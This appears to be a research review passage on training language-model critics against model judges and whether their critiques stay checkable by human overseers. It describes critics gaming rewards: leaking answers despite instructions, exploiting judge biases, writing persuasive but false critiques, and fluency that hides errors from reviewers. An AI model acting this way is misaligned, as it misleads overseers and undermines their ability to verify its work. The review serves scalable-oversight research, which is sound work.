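# Keeping critiques checkable by people when critics are trained against model judges

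## What does it mean for a machine-written critique to be checkable?

A critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer, usually from another language model, and writes a critique that points out flaws in the answer. Developers build critics because people miss many of the mistakes in what models write, often without knowing it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

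A critique can have two readers. The reviser is the model that rewrites its answer after reading the critique, and the overseer is the person who uses the critique to decide whether the answer is acceptable. Research on the two has been separate, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Work on self-correction uses critiques to improve a model's final answer, while work on scalable oversight uses them to help a person judge answers correctly, without changing the model's ability. The same critique may be useful for one of these purposes and not the other.

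Developers often train critics by reinforcement learning. The critic writes many critiques, each receives a score (the reward), and training makes critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. This strengthens any habit that raises the score but does not reinforce qualities that leave it unchanged. The score can come from a person or from a model judge, a model whose score or preference serves as the critic's training reward. The judge may grade the critique directly, or it may grade downstream improvement, the gain in quality or correctness from the first answer to the one revised after the critique.

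### One function and three critiques

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic, CriticGPT, with a task from the study by Perry and colleagues: write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. A simplified answer might look like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
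        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

The second line expands the path to its full form and removes detours such as "..", which means "go up one directory". The third line tests whether the result begins with /safedir. That test is the mistake, because a neighbouring directory called /safedir_old begins with the same characters.

A concrete critique of the function could read:

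> startswith() compares characters, not directories. The path /safedir_old/payroll.txt begins with /safedir, so the function opens that file even though it is outside the directory. The function could instead test whether os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) equals "/safedir".

A compressed critique could make the same point in eight words:

> Prefix collision in the containment check; use commonpath.

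And a false critique could sound like this:

> The function is open to directory traversal. It compares the path as plain text, so an attacker can start with the permitted prefix, add ".." segments to leave /safedir, and read any file on the server. The function should normalise the path before comparing it.

The first two are right. Python's documentation warns that a related function, commonprefix, is not secure for paths because it works one character at a time, and recommends commonpath. The false critique describes a well-known kind of attack, but the function already defends against it. Given /safedir/../etc/passwd, the second line produces /etc/passwd, and the third line rejects it.

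Programmers make this mistake in released software too. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's blog post, describes it in a program that gives AI applications access to chosen folders on a user's computer. Allowing the folder /mnt/finance/data also gave access to /mnt/finance/data-archived. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), summarizes the same flaw with the phrase "colliding path prefix". Anyone who sees the two folder names can follow the problem, but the phrase alone helps mainly readers who already know what sort of collision to look for.

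A capable reviser would probably replace the test with commonpath whether it was given the concrete critique or the compressed one. The flaw and its remedy appear many times in its training text, so the word "commonpath" is enough to prompt the fix. Both critiques would then produce the same downstream improvement and earn the same reward. The false critique might lead the reviser to normalise the path a second time and leave the hole open. But a reviser that rewrites the whole function may also fix the real flaw, and the false critique would then be rewarded for a repair it didn't suggest.

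A specific example makes it easier for the overseer to confirm a true critique or refute a false one. With the concrete critique, a person who barely knows Python can compare two strings and see that the claim holds. The compressed critique leaves the overseer to work out what collides with what and to find an example alone, so someone short of time will either take it on trust or ignore it. The false critique is the most dangerous of the three, because an overseer who has heard of directory traversal may recognise the pattern and agree. That overseer would be right to reject the function, but for the wrong reason, and would then accept a "corrected" version that still opens /safedir_old/payroll.txt. If the false critique had included an input that supposedly triggers the bug, the overseer could have run the function on it and seen that the claim was wrong.

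### Measuring legibility

Legibility is how reliably and quickly a person can tell whether a text's claims are right, so it can be measured by accuracy and time. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured both by giving contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each model-written solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the term judgment accuracy for the share of a model's answers that people correctly classify as right or wrong. Accuracy and time need to be measured separately. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares four ways of displaying a model's reasoning, and found that people checked most accurately with an interactive graph, but the differences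 in response time were not statistically significant.

All of these studies concern solutions and answers. To measure the legibility of a critique, an experimenter would show the overseer the task, the answer and the critique, and ask whether the critique's claims are right. The overseer's verdict on the answer is a separate measurement. An experimenter who recorded only that verdict would count the false critique of the file-path function as a success.

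The test material also has to include false critiques, because an overseer who believes everything gets a perfect score on true ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, deal with the same problem for answers. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer blindly is right 90% of the time. Their measure first asks for a judgement of the bare answer, and then for a judgement of the answer together with the model's justification. This sorts the answers into four groups:

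- right answers that the first judgement accepted (true positives, TP)
- wrong answers that it rejected (true negatives, TN)
- wrong answers that it accepted (false positives, FP)
- right answers that it rejected (false negatives, FN)

The score is the plain average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups once the justification is available:

v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_TN + v_FP + v_FN)

Guessing gives 0.5. A justification gains credit when it corrects a mistaken first judgement and loses credit when it makes a correct one wrong. The scheme could be applied to critiques by having the rater judge the critique's claim first without its supporting detail and then with it.

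Checkability is the same property measured with a weaker model, the verifier, in place of the person. Kirchner and colleagues use such verifiers in the prover-verifier game, which trains a strong model to convince a weaker one and trains the weaker one to resist being fooled. A verifier is cheaper than a panel of contractors, and researchers can vary how much weaker it is than the model it checks. Only a test on people can settle how well it stands in for them.

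### Readability, persuasiveness and faithfulness

Readability is how easily a person follows a text. The false critique above is very readable. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured both ease of reading and success at checking. Fifty participants recruited in university classes saw reasoning by the model GPT-5 in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained one deliberately inserted error. Participants rated a format that states a plan and then carries it out as easier to understand than one that splits the problem into ordered subproblems (3.62 against 3.28 on a five-point scale). Yet they found the step with the error in 57.1% of cases with the plan and 90.5% with the subproblems.

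Participants' preferences were no better a guide to how well they checked. The plan format won the most votes overall, but plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. Participants located 95.5% of the errors in it and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct texts, against 19.2% for the plan format. Each of these percentages rests on fewer than 50 judgements, and the formats did not all carry errors in the same set of problems, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Still, participants did not check best with the format they liked most, which is a reason not to rely only on asking overseers which critiques they find clear.

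Rewriting for style does not reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues had a model rephrase justifications of mathematical answers in a numbered, more formal or simpler style, without changing the answer. On grade-school problems, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models tested, and simplification lowered it most, by up to 0.080. Models did the rating, so the results are evidence about checkability more than legibility. Zhu and colleagues' explanation, that a new style adds no information that could expose an error, would also apply to people.

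Persuasiveness is a text's ability to win agreement, whether or not its claims are right. A critique is legible if readers accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues saw persuasiveness and legibility diverge during the training of one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B. Among wrong answers that the model raters had accepted before seeing the reasoning, the share they rejected after reading it fell from 0.717 before preference training to 0.602 afterwards. Preference training favours the kind of answer that raters prefer. The researchers suspect that more fluent reasoning had removed the cues that could help a reader notice an error.

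An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution without considering how the model reasoned about it. A critic might flag the startswith() test only because similar code appeared in many vulnerability reports in its training data. The overseer can still check the concrete critique, even though it doesn't mention that reason. Conversely, "this resembles insecure code" could be a faithful report but would give the overseer nothing to test.

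### Why models do the judging

Developers use model judges mainly because human judgement is slow and expensive. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) gives the usual reasons, which are a reward signal that scales and less dependence on costly human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gave an early estimate of $0.06 for a model to choose between two summaries and $0.67 for a person. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) classified German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, paying $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per label from GPT-5.2. They still used human labels as the standard for the final evaluation. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical evaluation task in which a model judge needed 96% less time than human experts.

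Judging a critique of code is much harder than labelling a short comment. Contractors working for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique. Rating a finished critique should take less time, but the researchers note that contractors may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims.

The number of judgements is the larger obstacle. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), each critic wrote four critiques of each of 8,000 answers. The model that had written the answer revised it five times after every critique, and a model judge compared each revision with the original in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. The critique's reward was the share of comparisons that its revisions won, with ties counting half. Each critic therefore required 320,000 judgements.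 *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites about three minutes for one human evaluation. At that rate, the comparisons would take people 16,000 hours, or 8,000 if they saw each pair only once.

Here the judge compares two answers, and nobody grades the critique. The compressed critique of the file-path function would get the same reward as the concrete one whenever the reviser makes the same repair, so training does not encourage the critic to spell out an example. A judge that does read the critique brings its own knowledge and biases, including the preference for longer texts named in the title of *Verbosity Bias*.

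A text that informs a model may not inform a person. Zhu and colleagues gave three model raters and 19 undergraduates the same answers to competition mathematics problems. Justifications raised the models' accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848, while the students' accuracy went from 0.836 to 0.809. With eight answers per student in each condition, the students' small fall may be chance, but they showed no sign of the models' large gain. The models had to answer without room to reason, so the justifications supplied reasoning they lacked, most of which the students could already work out for themselves. With critiques of code, the model may well know more than the overseer, as when it recognises the term "prefix collision" and the overseer does not.

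Kirchner and colleagues showed that training a model to maximize a score can make its writing harder for people to check. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on grade-school math problems, with rewards from a program that checked only the final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the ones it wrote before training.

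## What does training against a model judge teach a critic?

The model in that last experiment wrote solutions, and its reward depended on its own answers. A critic's reward often depends on a text that the critic did not write. One round of training usually has five steps:

1. A model writes a first answer to a task, such as the function that opens files in /safedir.
2. The critic reads the task and the answer and writes several critiques, typically between four and sixteen.
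3. The reviser, usually the model that wrote the first answer, rewrites it after reading each critique. In most systems only the critic learns, and the reviser stays fixed.
4. A test program, an answer key or a model judge scores each revised answer.
5. The training algorithm updates the critic on the basis of these scores.

If the judge grades the critique directly, there is no need for a reviser. Write x for the task, y₀ for the first answer, c for the critique and y₁ for the revised answer. The judge's score of the critique is then

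r_judge = J(x, y₀, c)

With Q for quality, downstream improvement is

r_down = Q(x, y₁) − Q(x, y₀)

If Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a critique earns 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise. The critique c does not appear in this formula, so the compressed critique of the file-path function could earn as much as the concrete one.

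*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives more credit for the same gain when the first answer is already good. The reward is ln((1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)), where s₀ and s₁ are the scores before and after revision and η is a small constant. With η at 0.01, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.61, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. Other researchers leave out Q(x, y₀) and reward only the quality of the revised answer. This makes no difference if the algorithm compares critiques of the same first answer, because subtracting Q(x, y₀) would lower all their scores equally.

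Unlike RCO, the method of Yu and colleagues, the four systems described below train without a model judge, because their tasks have tests, reference texts or known answers that can be used to score the revision. This removes one source of error, but the reward still doesn't score the critique itself. Any weakness caused by that omission would remain if a model judge scored the revision.

### From text overlap to program tests

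In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter critic to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger that they treated as fixed. The tasks were planning everyday actions, summarizing passages and alphabetizing words. They first trained the critic on example critiques, some written by people and some generated by a program. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the critic according to how closely GPT-3's revised text matched a reference text. For plans and summaries, they measured the match with ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases.

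The results varied by task. On planning, the revised plans scored 15.8 for single-word overlap after the fixed instruction "Improve the answer," 22.1 after the trained critic's critiques, and 40.7 after critiques written by people.

Akyürek and colleagues also considered whether the critiques might drift from ordinary language during training, since nothing in the reward prevented it. They saw little sign of this and describe most critiques as intelligible. That impression comes from informally reading samples and doesn't establish whether a reader could tell right critiques from wrong ones.

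Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, scored critiques with program tests instead of text overlap. In their system, CTRL, the critic and the reviser both start from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Its reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training set had 18,820 competitive programming problems.

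Before reinforcement learning, the critic was trained on critiques that a model had written with access to the test results. This training alone did little to improve revisions. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, revisions based on the critic's feedback fixed wrong programs on 3.52% of problems and broke correct ones on 3.03%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 4.73% and 0.85%. The final critic raised the share of solved problems from 7.88% to 11.76% with one critique and to 16.24% with five rounds. With one critique, it also raised the share solved by GPT-4o, a stronger reviser, from 20.61% to 23.03%.

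### Which part of a critique earned the reward?

Like the RL4F researchers, Xie and colleagues began with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict how much reward a text will earn. Comparing the prediction with the actual reward helps determine which parts of the text to strengthen, a problem known as credit assignment.

The value network's predictions were unstable for critiques. It had to predict how another model would respond, and one critique can lead to many different revisions. Xie and colleagues also argue that it is hard to tell which sentence of a critique led to the reward, because the parts depend on each other. For example, an accurate diagnosis may be useless without a good suggestion.

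They switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. For each first program the critic writes eight critiques, and each leads to one revised program. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each critique, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Here R_i is the critique's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight revised programs pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and that program provides no training signal for the critic.

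GRPO avoids the credit assignment problem by giving every word in a critique the same advantage. A false sentence in a successful critique therefore becomes more likely along with the true ones.

One of the sample critiques that Xie and colleagues print mixes a correct point with a false one. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critique mentions the overlap in a confusing clause, then falsely claims that the program does not consider every substring. It recommends checking all substrings with nested loops.

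A reviser that follows this advice can write a correct program without repairing the double count. An overseer, however, would have to find an example like "10" without help, and might believe the false claim. Advice of this kind may also help explain why programs revised with CTRL's help timed out more often than first programs on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark (16.61% against 10.54%). Xie and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the revised programs being more comprehensive. They report no test of whether people could check the critiques.

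### Adding a reward for the verdict

A critic can be good at recognising wrong answers and still write unhelpful critiques. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained a critic on about 10,000 examples with correct verdicts and tested it on AIME25, problems from the 2025 round of an American mathematics competition. The critic judged 80.6% of answers correctly, up from 51.8% before training. But its critiques raised the reviser's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The researchers found that the critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and that many of its suggestions were vague or just restated the problem.

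They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

R = R_verdict + λ · R_revision

R_verdict is 1 if the critic correctly says whether the answer is right. R_revision is the share of eight revised answers that are right, and it counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic said so. The weight λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps and 1 for the next 300. (Critique-RL, a related system, also trains the verdict before the feedback.)

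With this training, accuracy on AIME25 after one critique and revision rose from 14.4% to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 49.1% to 56.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger reasoning model of similar size. When Tang and colleagues continued training with λ at 0, which removes the reward for successful revisions, the first model still reached 19.6%, so that reward accounts for only 1.6 points of its 6.8-point gain. Better verdicts raise accuracy by themselves because the reviser rewrites only the answers that the critic rejects.

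Some evidence suggests that the critiques themselves became more accurate. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the wrong step in a mathematical solution, one critic's score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 after training and the other's from 68.8 to 77.1. To score the critics, another model read each critique and identified which step the critic had called wrong. Finding the wrong step is closer to what an overseer needs than a successful revision is, but the critic's explanation of the error could still be incorrect.

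Meanwhile, average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) for one critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of more detailed critiques, but an overseer would also have more to read. The evaluation relied on answer keys and models rather than human readers.

### Advisors trained from task outcomes

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a search engine. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, October 2026) describes Caddie, a system that trains a critic to advise an agent while the agent is still working. Caddie interrupts the agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 different pieces of advice. The agent then continues separately from each one. Advice earns 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails.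 Training the critic, which has 4 billion parameters, requires no example critiques.

The researchers trained separate critics for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. With the critics' advice, the agent used in training more than doubled its success rate on ALFWorld and on a version of MuSiQue where it searched a supplied set of passages. In that version, the advice also raised the success rates of three agents not used in training by 9 to 13 percentage points. When those three agents searched Wikipedia instead, their gains fell to between 0.8 and 6.2 points.

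Like CTRL's, the evaluation measures whether the task succeeds. Polezhaev and colleagues say that written advice makes potential errors easier to interpret than a score alone does, but they report no experiment in which people tried to check the advice.

### How much of the gain comes from the critique's content?

A reviser may correct an answer simply because it gets another chance. Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers. It fixes 20 of them when it tries again with no critique, 28 when told to "check your work", and 35 after reading the trained critic's critiques. Measured from the first answers, downstream improvement is 35 points. Only 15 of these points exceed what a plain second attempt achieves, and 8 of those 15 come from a sentence that would fit any answer:

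35 − 20 = (28 − 20) + (35 − 28) = 8 + 7

Only 7 points come from the content of the critiques. They don't show that the critiques would inform a person, because a critique could contain a finished answer for the reviser to copy. A real test would also have to include answers that were right to begin with, since asking the reviser to try again can lead it to replace them with wrong ones.

The published systems allow a rough version of this comparison. In the first row of the table below, the middle column gives the result with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." In the other rows, it gives the result with critiques from an untrained model. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

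| System and task | No critique | Fixed or untrained critique | Trained critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, alphabetical order | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, CodeContests | 7.9 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Tang and colleagues, AIME25, Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| Polezhaev and colleagues, MuSiQue, supplied passages | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 |
| Polezhaev and colleagues, MuSiQue, Wikipedia | 10.4 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
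| Polezhaev and colleagues, ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 49.7 |

In the alphabetical-order task, an untrained model's critiques produced almost all of the gain. The remaining 0.2 points are about two lists in a test set of 1,000. In most of the other rows, the trained critic's gain was far larger than the untrained model's, so prompting a second attempt cannot be the whole explanation. However, the middle column is an imperfect stand-in for "check your work", because an untrained model's critiques have some content.

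In the invented example, the training reward only weakly favours the better critique. If the reviser makes one attempt per critique, the specific critique scores higher than "check your work" in about 25% of comparisons, lower in 18%, and the same in 57%. The critic therefore needs many comparisons to learn the difference.

Subtracting the result of a run without a critique measures the gain more fairly, but it doesn't give the critic a new goal. Polezhaev and colleagues tried using the result of such a run as the baseline instead of the group's average. In theory, before the algorithm limits large updates, this doesn't change the average direction of training. In practice it may even reinforce mediocre critiques. Against a baseline of 20%, for example, "check your work" has a positive advantage of 8 points, although better critiques exist. In their trial this version improved early and later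 fell behind, but they monitored it on only 20 tasks and draw no firm conclusion.

### Four ways to earn reward without informing anyone

A critic can learn to hand over the answer. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics, it began to supply solutions that the agent could follow directly after a few hundred training steps. The reward favours this because a correct solution that the agent always copies leads to success every time, and no other critique can earn more. General advice might lead to success 60% of the time, because the agent still has to do the remaining work.

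Tasks that require searching or acting make it harder for a critic to give away the answer, because it may lack the necessary information, but it can still happen. In a web research task, one piece of Caddie's advice began "Return the final answer:" and gave the title of a paper that the agent had already found. The critic had been trained on MuSiQue, where its instructions were not to answer the question. CTRL's prompt also forbids direct solutions, but one of the printed critiques sets out a complete algorithm in numbered steps. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak the solution from their initial training data, but their reward has no penalty for leaks.

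An answer that an overseer can easily verify, such as the title of a paper, may still be useful. If the answer is the result of a difficult calculation, the overseer learns only that two models disagree, not which is wrong or where. Developers could forbid critics from recommending concrete actions, but this might also remove useful advice.

**Prompting a second attempt** also works on some revisers, as the alphabetical-order results show. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the reviser instead of the critic, and used fixed messages that challenged the answer, asked for verification or expressed approval. The messages contained no knowledge of the task. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice earth science questions corrected none of its wrong answers after such messages and spoiled 1.6% of all answers. After training, it corrected 22.8% and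 spoiled 3.6%, though part of the improvement came from a separate model that settled the final answer.

A critic paired with such a reviser could earn much of its reward no matter what it wrote. Training might then lead the critic to write only stock phrases, but this is still conjecture. The vague suggestions that Tang and colleagues describe came from supervised training, before the critic received any reward for revisions, and they hardly helped the reviser.

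A critic might learn to earn reward by **exploiting the judge's biases** instead of finding real flaws. We can't tell from RL4F, CTRL, RefCritic or Caddie whether this happens, because no model judge supplied their training rewards. A judge that grades critiques directly might give a high score to the false warning about directory traversal, because it describes a familiar attack in confident terms. A judge that compares answers might prefer longer ones, and a critic could then earn reward by telling the reviser to add material.

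**Cues for a particular reviser** are a less clear case. Researchers have observed that a critique's usefulness depends on who receives it. Polezhaev and colleagues first trained the agent on MuSiQue, which brought its success rate to 49.7% with the supplied passages. A critic trained with the original agent added only 2 points, while one trained with the improved agent added almost 14. Li and colleagues report that a fixed critic becomes less useful as its reviser learns, so they train the two together. Researchers working on actor-conditioned critics also alternate between training the critic and training the model it advises.

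Much of this may be sensible tailoring to the agent. On web research tasks, a small agent tended to stop too early, so it benefited most from advice to search for specific evidence. A larger agent tended to keep searching, so it benefited most from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. "Answer now" is readable and may be what the larger agent needs, but it does not help an overseer decide whether the answer is right.

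A more worrying possibility, though still conjecture, is that the critic learns phrases that mean little to people but reliably trigger better revisions. Caddie's gains with unfamiliar agents are evidence against this as the main explanation for its results, since such phrases would probably not work on a model that took no part in training. But language models can share knowledge and habits that an overseer lacks, so advice that transfers between them may still be hard for a person to check.

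## Do critiques that work on a model also work on a person?

A critique that helps a reviser should also help an overseer, because both need to know what is wrong and where, and a false claim can mislead either of them. The transfer hypothesis is therefore that people will judge answers more accurately as the critic's reward from models rises. The divergence hypothesis is that, under optimisation, a higher reward will not reliably make people more accurate, because some of what raises it may work only on models, or may persuade people without informing them.

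Both could be true of the same critic at different times. Early training might remove obvious errors, which would help every reader, and later training might exploit whatever weaknesses remain.

### Two ways to train a critic with the same judge

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, by training critics in two ways and asking people to compare the critiques. One way was their own method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which rewards a critique c by how often revisions based on it beat the first answer. They call this reward critique utility, or CU(c).

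Training then moves the critic towards a distribution in which

p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(CU(c) / β)

where p(c) is the probability that the untrained critic would write the critique. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, a critique with a utility of 0.9 gains a factor of about 20 over one with a utility of 0.6, so moderate differences in what the reviser does have a large effect on what the critic learns to write.

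The rival method, DPCO (Direct Preferences of Critique Optimization), uses the same judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, but no reviser. The judge reads two critiques of one answer and picks the better one, and training makes the chosen critique more likely relative to the rejected one. DPCO used more training answers to even out the number of judgements between the two methods. The main difference is therefore that the judge reads revised answers in RCO and critiques in DPCO.

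RCO did much better than DPCO when GPT-4 scored the results. For critics built on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, average critique utility was 84.3% after RCO, 72.9% after DPCO and 75.8% with no critic training. RCO also did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where answers were checked against a key. There, 71.0% of revised answers were right with RCO's critiques, 60.8% with DPCO's and 54.4% when the reviser had no critique.

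### What people preferred, and why

For the human evaluation, Yu and colleagues sampled 200 answers, 40 from each of five tasks: dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. Three PhD students in computing compared RCO's critique of each answer with a critique from another source. Separately, they compared the revised answers that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat produced from the two critiques. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that RCO won, tied and lost.

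| RCO compared with | Critiques: won / tied / lost | Revised answers: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no critic training | 48.0 / 35.0 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 24.5 / 26.5 |
| DPCO | 38.0 / 32.5 / 29.5 | 47.5 / 25.5 / 27.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, no critic training | 66.0 / 18.5 / 15.5 | 43.0 / 33.5 / 23.5 |

The students preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained model's by a wide margin, which fits the hypothesis that critiques that work on a model also work on a person. They preferred RCO's critiques to DPCO's by only 76 wins to 59 losses, which could be chance, and they liked DPCO's more in dialogue and question answering. Their preference for RCO's revised answers was clearer, at 95 wins to 54 losses.

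A preferred critique doesn't guarantee a better revision, as Yu and colleagues point out. The critiques from the 70-billion-parameter model were by far the least popular of the three alternatives, but the answers revised with them did about as well against RCO as those revised with the other two alternatives. The students also agreed with each other less about critiques, with pairs giving the same verdict on 58.5% to 63% of them, compared with 73.5% to 79.5% of the revised answers.

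After choosing a critique, each student picked the main reason from four options: accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructiveness. Yu and colleagues report that RCO's critiques stood out as correct, clear and constructive, and DPCO's as more thorough. They also call DPCO's suggestions "vague", but that word was not on the students' list and comes from the researchers' own reading of the critiques.

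The instructions told the students to judge which critique was better "for refinement of the actor model", meaning the reviser, and to look especially at the suggestions for improvement. So the students were estimating what would help a model. They did not have to decide whether an answer was acceptable or detect false critiques.

### Preferring a critique and judging it correctly

An example from Yu and colleagues shows why this omission matters. A user had asked for a recipe for koldskål, a Danish dessert made with soured milk. The first answer was a long list of vegetables and fruit, with quantities such as 3/4 cup of chopped onion. DPCO's critique wrongly described koldskål as a soup with pickled vegetables, and the reviser then put pickled cabbage in the next recipe. The students preferred RCO's critique, mainly for its accuracy. It described the dish correctly but wrongly claimed that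 the answer gave no quantities. DPCO's critique contained the same error, so choosing between the two could not expose it.

In a second example, the critique helped the reviser but could mislead an overseer. The question was how many grams of chips someone can eat with 200 calories left for the day, if a 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each. The right answer is 48. The first answer was a short program that assumed 4 grams per calorie and returned 800, more than two bags. RCO's critique objected to this assumption but misstated it as 4 calories per gram.

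That is backwards, and these chips do have about 4 calories per gram (1,250 / 300 ≈ 4.2). An overseer who checked the objection against the bag would find the supposed assumption harmless and might accept the program. The critique also included an instruction to use the information in the question, and the reviser calculated the ratio correctly, so a reward for downstream improvement would give the critique full credit.

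Overseers can even come to prefer a critic's critiques while judging its claims less accurately. In an invented example, overseers read equal numbers of true and false claims from a critic. Before the critic is trained, they accept 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so they judge 75% of the claims correctly. After training, the critic writes more fluently, and they accept 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. They now agree with the critic more often and would probably say they prefer its critiques, but they judge only 65% of its claims correctly. An experimenter who asked only for preferences would record this as an improvement.

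### Debaters selected to persuade a model

Research on debate comes closer to testing accuracy, because participants had to pick the right answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. In a debate, two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The copies could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

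The debaters were not trained for the task. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, then acted as the judge and selected the most persuasive one. Selecting the best of several texts applies the same kind of pressure as training, but usually less.

In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. People therefore judged more accurately with arguments that a model had selected to persuade a model than with no arguments, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models.

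This supports the transfer hypothesis, but it does not show that the selection helped. In Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments with people, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, and one of those experiments used no selection among arguments. The experiments used different questions and prompts, so they can't be compared closely, but they give no sign that stronger selection made people more accurate.

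Khan and colleagues did vary the strength of selection with model judges. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A critic that writes a single critique is more like a consultant in that no opponent answers it, although nobody assigns it a wrong position to defend. The errors that human judges made also suggest that having an opponent matters. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, they failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence.

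Khan and colleagues also found that people and models differ in what persuades them. They tested two weaker debaters, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Model judges had rated the gap in persuasiveness between these two as larger than the gap between the Claude debater and the much stronger debater from the main test, but the two weaker debaters produced very similar results with people. Both left people less accurate than the stronger debater had, so the models' ratings were a rough guide to what helped people but a poor guide to finer differences.

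Much of the benefit may have come from the verified quotes. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, and a model judge became less accurate when the debaters could not use them. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a debater could invent another version of the story. A quote gives the reader something to compare with the source, as the path /safedir_old/payroll.txt did in the concrete critique of the file function.

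Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters by having models debate themselves. On a task with long reading passages, judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not improve accuracy in the same way. All the judges were language models, however, so the experiment measured checkability but did not test legibility.

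### Models trained on substitutes for human approval

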